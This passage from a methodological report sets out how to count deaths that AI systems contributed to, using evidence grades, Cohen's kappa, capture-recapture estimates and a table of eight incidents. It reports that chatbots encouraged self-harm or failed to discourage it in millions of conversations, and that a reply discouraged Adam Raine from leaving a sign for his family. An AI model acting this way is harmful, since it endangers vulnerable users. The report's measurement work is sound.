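- Moderate: outsiders can check some of the records, or a court has weighed evidence from both sides.
- Weak: the answer relies on one party's account or on news reports.

If there is too little evidence for even a weak answer, the coder enters "unclear". *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* similarly gives no estimate of total harm if the plausible range spans more than a factor of 100.

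Coders ask the same contribution question about the developer, the organisation using the system, the person operating it and anyone else involved. A fixed list of these parties makes it harder to overlook an institution, but it can also narrow what people write, which is why WHO bans lists and prompts from electronic death certificates. The form therefore needs blank lines as well as the list.

Every published total should come with a denominator for the same product and period. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* estimates that chatbots encouraged self-harm, or failed to discourage it, in 2.4 million US conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. Between those years, conversations in which users sought help with thoughts of self-harm rose from about 4 million to 12 million. The share with a bad reply therefore fell from 60% to 33%, even though the number of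 such replies grew. These are rough estimates that apply OpenAI's figures to all chatbots, and they concern replies rather than deaths.

Records also need dates and a history of changes. Paeth and colleagues consider some uncertainty about cause and severity unavoidable, so corrections will be routine. If an appeals court overturned the Benavides verdict, the number of formal findings would fall by one, but the evidence about how Autopilot behaved would not change. Keeping old versions would let readers see whether a total changed because of new deaths, new evidence or a new rule.

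Properly reviewing a random sample of deaths would take less work than reviewing every one. If a database lists 1,000 deaths with AI involvement, and reviewers find that AI contributed to 12 of 100 chosen at random, the best estimate for the whole database is 120, with a plausible range of about 60 to 200.

### Cohen's kappa

If two coders often disagree about the same records, the total depends on who did the coding. The simplest check is the percentage of records on which they agree, but some agreement happens by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. Suppose two people independently judge whether AI contributed to 100 deaths:

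| | Second coder: yes | Second coder: no |
|---|---|---|
| First coder: yes | 20 | 10 |
| First coder: no | 10 | 60 |

They agree on 80 deaths. Each answers "yes" 30% of the time, so by chance alone they would both answer "yes" in 9% of cases (0.3 × 0.3) and both "no" in 49% (0.7 × 0.7), a total of 58%. Kappa is the agreement beyond chance divided by the most there could be:

κ = (0.80 − 0.58) ÷ (1 − 0.58) ≈ 0.52

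A value of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement.

The correction for chance agreement matters most when an answer is rare. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026) compares how two people assigned 300 records to categories. For one rare category they agreed on 291 records (97%), but kappa was only 0.17. Neither person used the category for 290 of the records, both used it for one, and only one of them used it for the remaining nine. For a more common category, they agreed on 92% of records and kappa was 0.70. If AI contributes to only a few of the deaths in a database, two coders could agree on 97% of the deaths and still produce very different lists of the ones AI contributed to.

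Coders seem to find it harder to agree on what went wrong than on what harm resulted. Jiao and colleagues used a related measure, Krippendorff's alpha, and got 0.73 for the type of harm and 0.67 for the type of failure. Researchers conventionally want an alpha above 0.80 for firm conclusions. Allmendinger and colleagues had two language models code the same incidents, and kappa was 0.88 to 0.90 for the type of risk but as low as 0.66 for which organisation had used the system. Both models came from Anthropic, so they may share some mistakes that this comparison can't reveal.

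### Estimating the deaths that no list contains

Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, releasing them and seeing how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. The same method, capture–recapture, works with two incomplete lists of deaths. If one list has 60 deaths, another has 40 and 20 are on both, the second list contains a third of the deaths on the first. If it also contains a third of all deaths, the total is

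60 × 40 ÷ 20 = 120

The two lists name 80 people between them, so about 40 are missing from both.

Feldman and colleagues used the method to estimate how many people US police killed in 2015. They found 599 deaths only on the newspaper's list, 36 only in official death records and 487 in both:

Missing from both: 599 × 36 ÷ 487 ≈ 44

Total: 599 + 36 + 487 + 44 = 1,166

This calculation assumes that the lists are independent, meaning that being on one list makes a death no more or less likely to be on the other. Feldman and colleagues doubted this, since reporters and coroners both rely on information from the police. They repeated the estimate using the strongest dependence other researchers had found between comparable lists, which recorded killings in Syria, and the total rose only to 1,233. It changed little because the newspaper's list included nearly all the deaths in the official records.

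Lists of AI incidents violate the assumption much more seriously, because they mostly draw on the same news coverage. Suppose that AI contributed to 200 deaths and the press reported 50 of them. Two databases each find 80% of the reported deaths, independently of each other, so each has 40 and they share 32. The method gives

40 × 40 ÷ 32 = 50

Suppose 200 people died, the press reported 50 of the deaths, and databases built from press reports each contained 40. Comparing the databases would suggest a total of 50, so each would appear to be 80% complete when it contained only 20% of the deaths. Feldman and colleagues mention that several news-based lists of police killings contained a "nearly identical set of cases", but such lists would probably match whether or not the press had missed many other killings.

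A better pair of lists would be a news-based database and one that reporters have no influence over, such as a review of all suicides in one region that includes chat logs. Lawsuits are a poor second list because they generate news coverage. A third list lets researchers estimate some of the dependence between the lists. HRDAG, a group that estimates deaths in conflicts, generally uses three or more. Its *BJS Report on Arrest-Related Deaths* criticises a US government estimate, based on two lists, that 28% of police killings had gone unreported, and argues that the true number is probably much greater.

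Two lists can also overlap too little. If one covers mostly cars and the other mostly medical devices, they might share only 2 deaths instead of 20, and the estimate in the first example would rise from 120 to 1,200. Researchers should therefore estimate each type of harm separately. They may also need separate estimates for the number of people harmed and the number of incidents. *Probabilistic Estimation of Hidden Migrant Fatalities Along the Central Mediterranean Route* (2026) estimates that records contain 62–81% of deaths but only 53–72% of fatal incidents, as one would expect if larger disasters are more likely to be recorded.

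### Eight events under four rules

The table applies the proposed scheme to eight events from earlier sections. Sixteen people died in these events, which are illustrations and not a representative sample. "Formal finding" means a court, inquiry or official investigator has named the system or its design as a cause or contributing factor. Brackets mark software that applies fixed rules and counts as AI only under a broad definition.

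| Event | Deaths | Involvement | But-for contribution | Principal cause | Formal finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uber test car, Tempe | 1 | Yes | Yes (strong evidence) | Yes | No |
| Tesla on Autopilot, Key Largo | 1 | Yes | Yes (moderate) | No | Yes |
| Stationary Waymo hit from behind, San Francisco | 1 | Yes | No (moderate) | No | No |
| Adam Raine | 1 | Yes | Unclear | Unclear | No |
| Ultrasound that missed a leaking heart valve | 1 | Yes | Unclear | No | No |
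| Tumbler Ridge shooting | 9 | Unclear | Unclear | No | No |
| Martin Griffiths, Horizon | 1 | [Yes] | [Yes (moderate)] | [Yes] | No |
| Rhys Cauzzo, Robodebt | 1 | [Yes] | [Yes (moderate)] | No | [Yes] |
| **Total, narrow definition of AI** | | **5 to 14** | **2 to 13** | **1 to 2** | **1** |
| **Total, broad definition** | | **7 to 16** | **4 to 15** | **2 to 3** | **2** |

The lower figure in each range leaves out the unclear deaths and the upper figure includes them. Depending on the rule, the toll ranges from 1 to 16, and no death meets all four rules.

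Counting only deaths with a formal finding that software was a cause would not reliably select those with the strongest evidence that it contributed. That evidence is strongest for Tempe, but the NTSB left the software's failure out of its official list of causes. In the Key Largo case, a jury found that a defect in Autopilot was a legal cause, although the driver's actions started the chain of events.

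In the Tempe crash, the software is the principal cause because it was driving and failed to predict Herzberg's path. The operator then failed to intervene. Counting the last failure instead, as in the survey behind the 94% claim, would probably make the operator the principal cause. The ultrasound could hardly ever be a principal cause, because the patient's disease started the chain of events. The same is true of any software that diagnoses or warns.

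The ranges are wide mostly because of the Tumbler Ridge shooting. OpenAI flagged the shooter's conversations eight months before the attack, so whether ChatGPT counts as involved depends on the time limit. The unreleased chat history could show whether it contributed. If the toll counted events instead of people, the shooting would count as one instead of nine.

Some of the answers are open to dispute. Another coder might give more weight to the reply that discouraged Adam Raine from leaving a sign for his family, and enter "yes" for contribution with weak evidence. That would raise the lower total under the narrow definition from 2 to 3.

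### What each rule would encourage

Publishing safety records can change how companies behave. Allmendinger and colleagues cite research showing that injuries at US mines fell after operators had to include their safety records in financial filings. They also found that companies report fewer than 2% of AI incidents, so a toll would rely mostly on evidence from others. Companies, campaigners and regulators would have reasons to influence the count.

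If the toll counts involvement, a company can lower it by never checking whether its product was in use, or by designing software to switch off before a crash, which is why NHTSA's 30-second window is useful. Campaigners would like this rule because it gives the largest totals, and those totals would keep growing with the number of users even if products became safer. Regulators may like it too, because it makes companies less reluctant to report.

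Counting contributions makes logs more important. If coders leave out every unclear death, a company that deletes its logs gets a lower total. Publishing a range reduces the incentive to delete logs, because unclear deaths still count toward the upper figure. Campaigners and companies would also disagree about what to compare a product with. Campaigners would probably compare it with a perfect product, and companies would probably compare it with having no product at all, so the proposed record has a separate answer for each comparison.

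Counting only principal causes would give companies a reason to keep a person nominally in charge, even if that person had little chance of stopping a failure. Regulators would also miss most failures in warning systems, though they might like having totals that add up neatly.

Formal findings are the hardest to influence after the event, but companies can often prevent a finding by settling, as happened in the Garcia case. A rule that counts formal findings would give campaigners a reason to fund test cases and oppose settlements, though a bereaved family may want to settle. It would also give regulators a reason not to investigate, because a country that investigated every suspicious death would record a higher toll than one that investigated none, even if its AI systems were safer.
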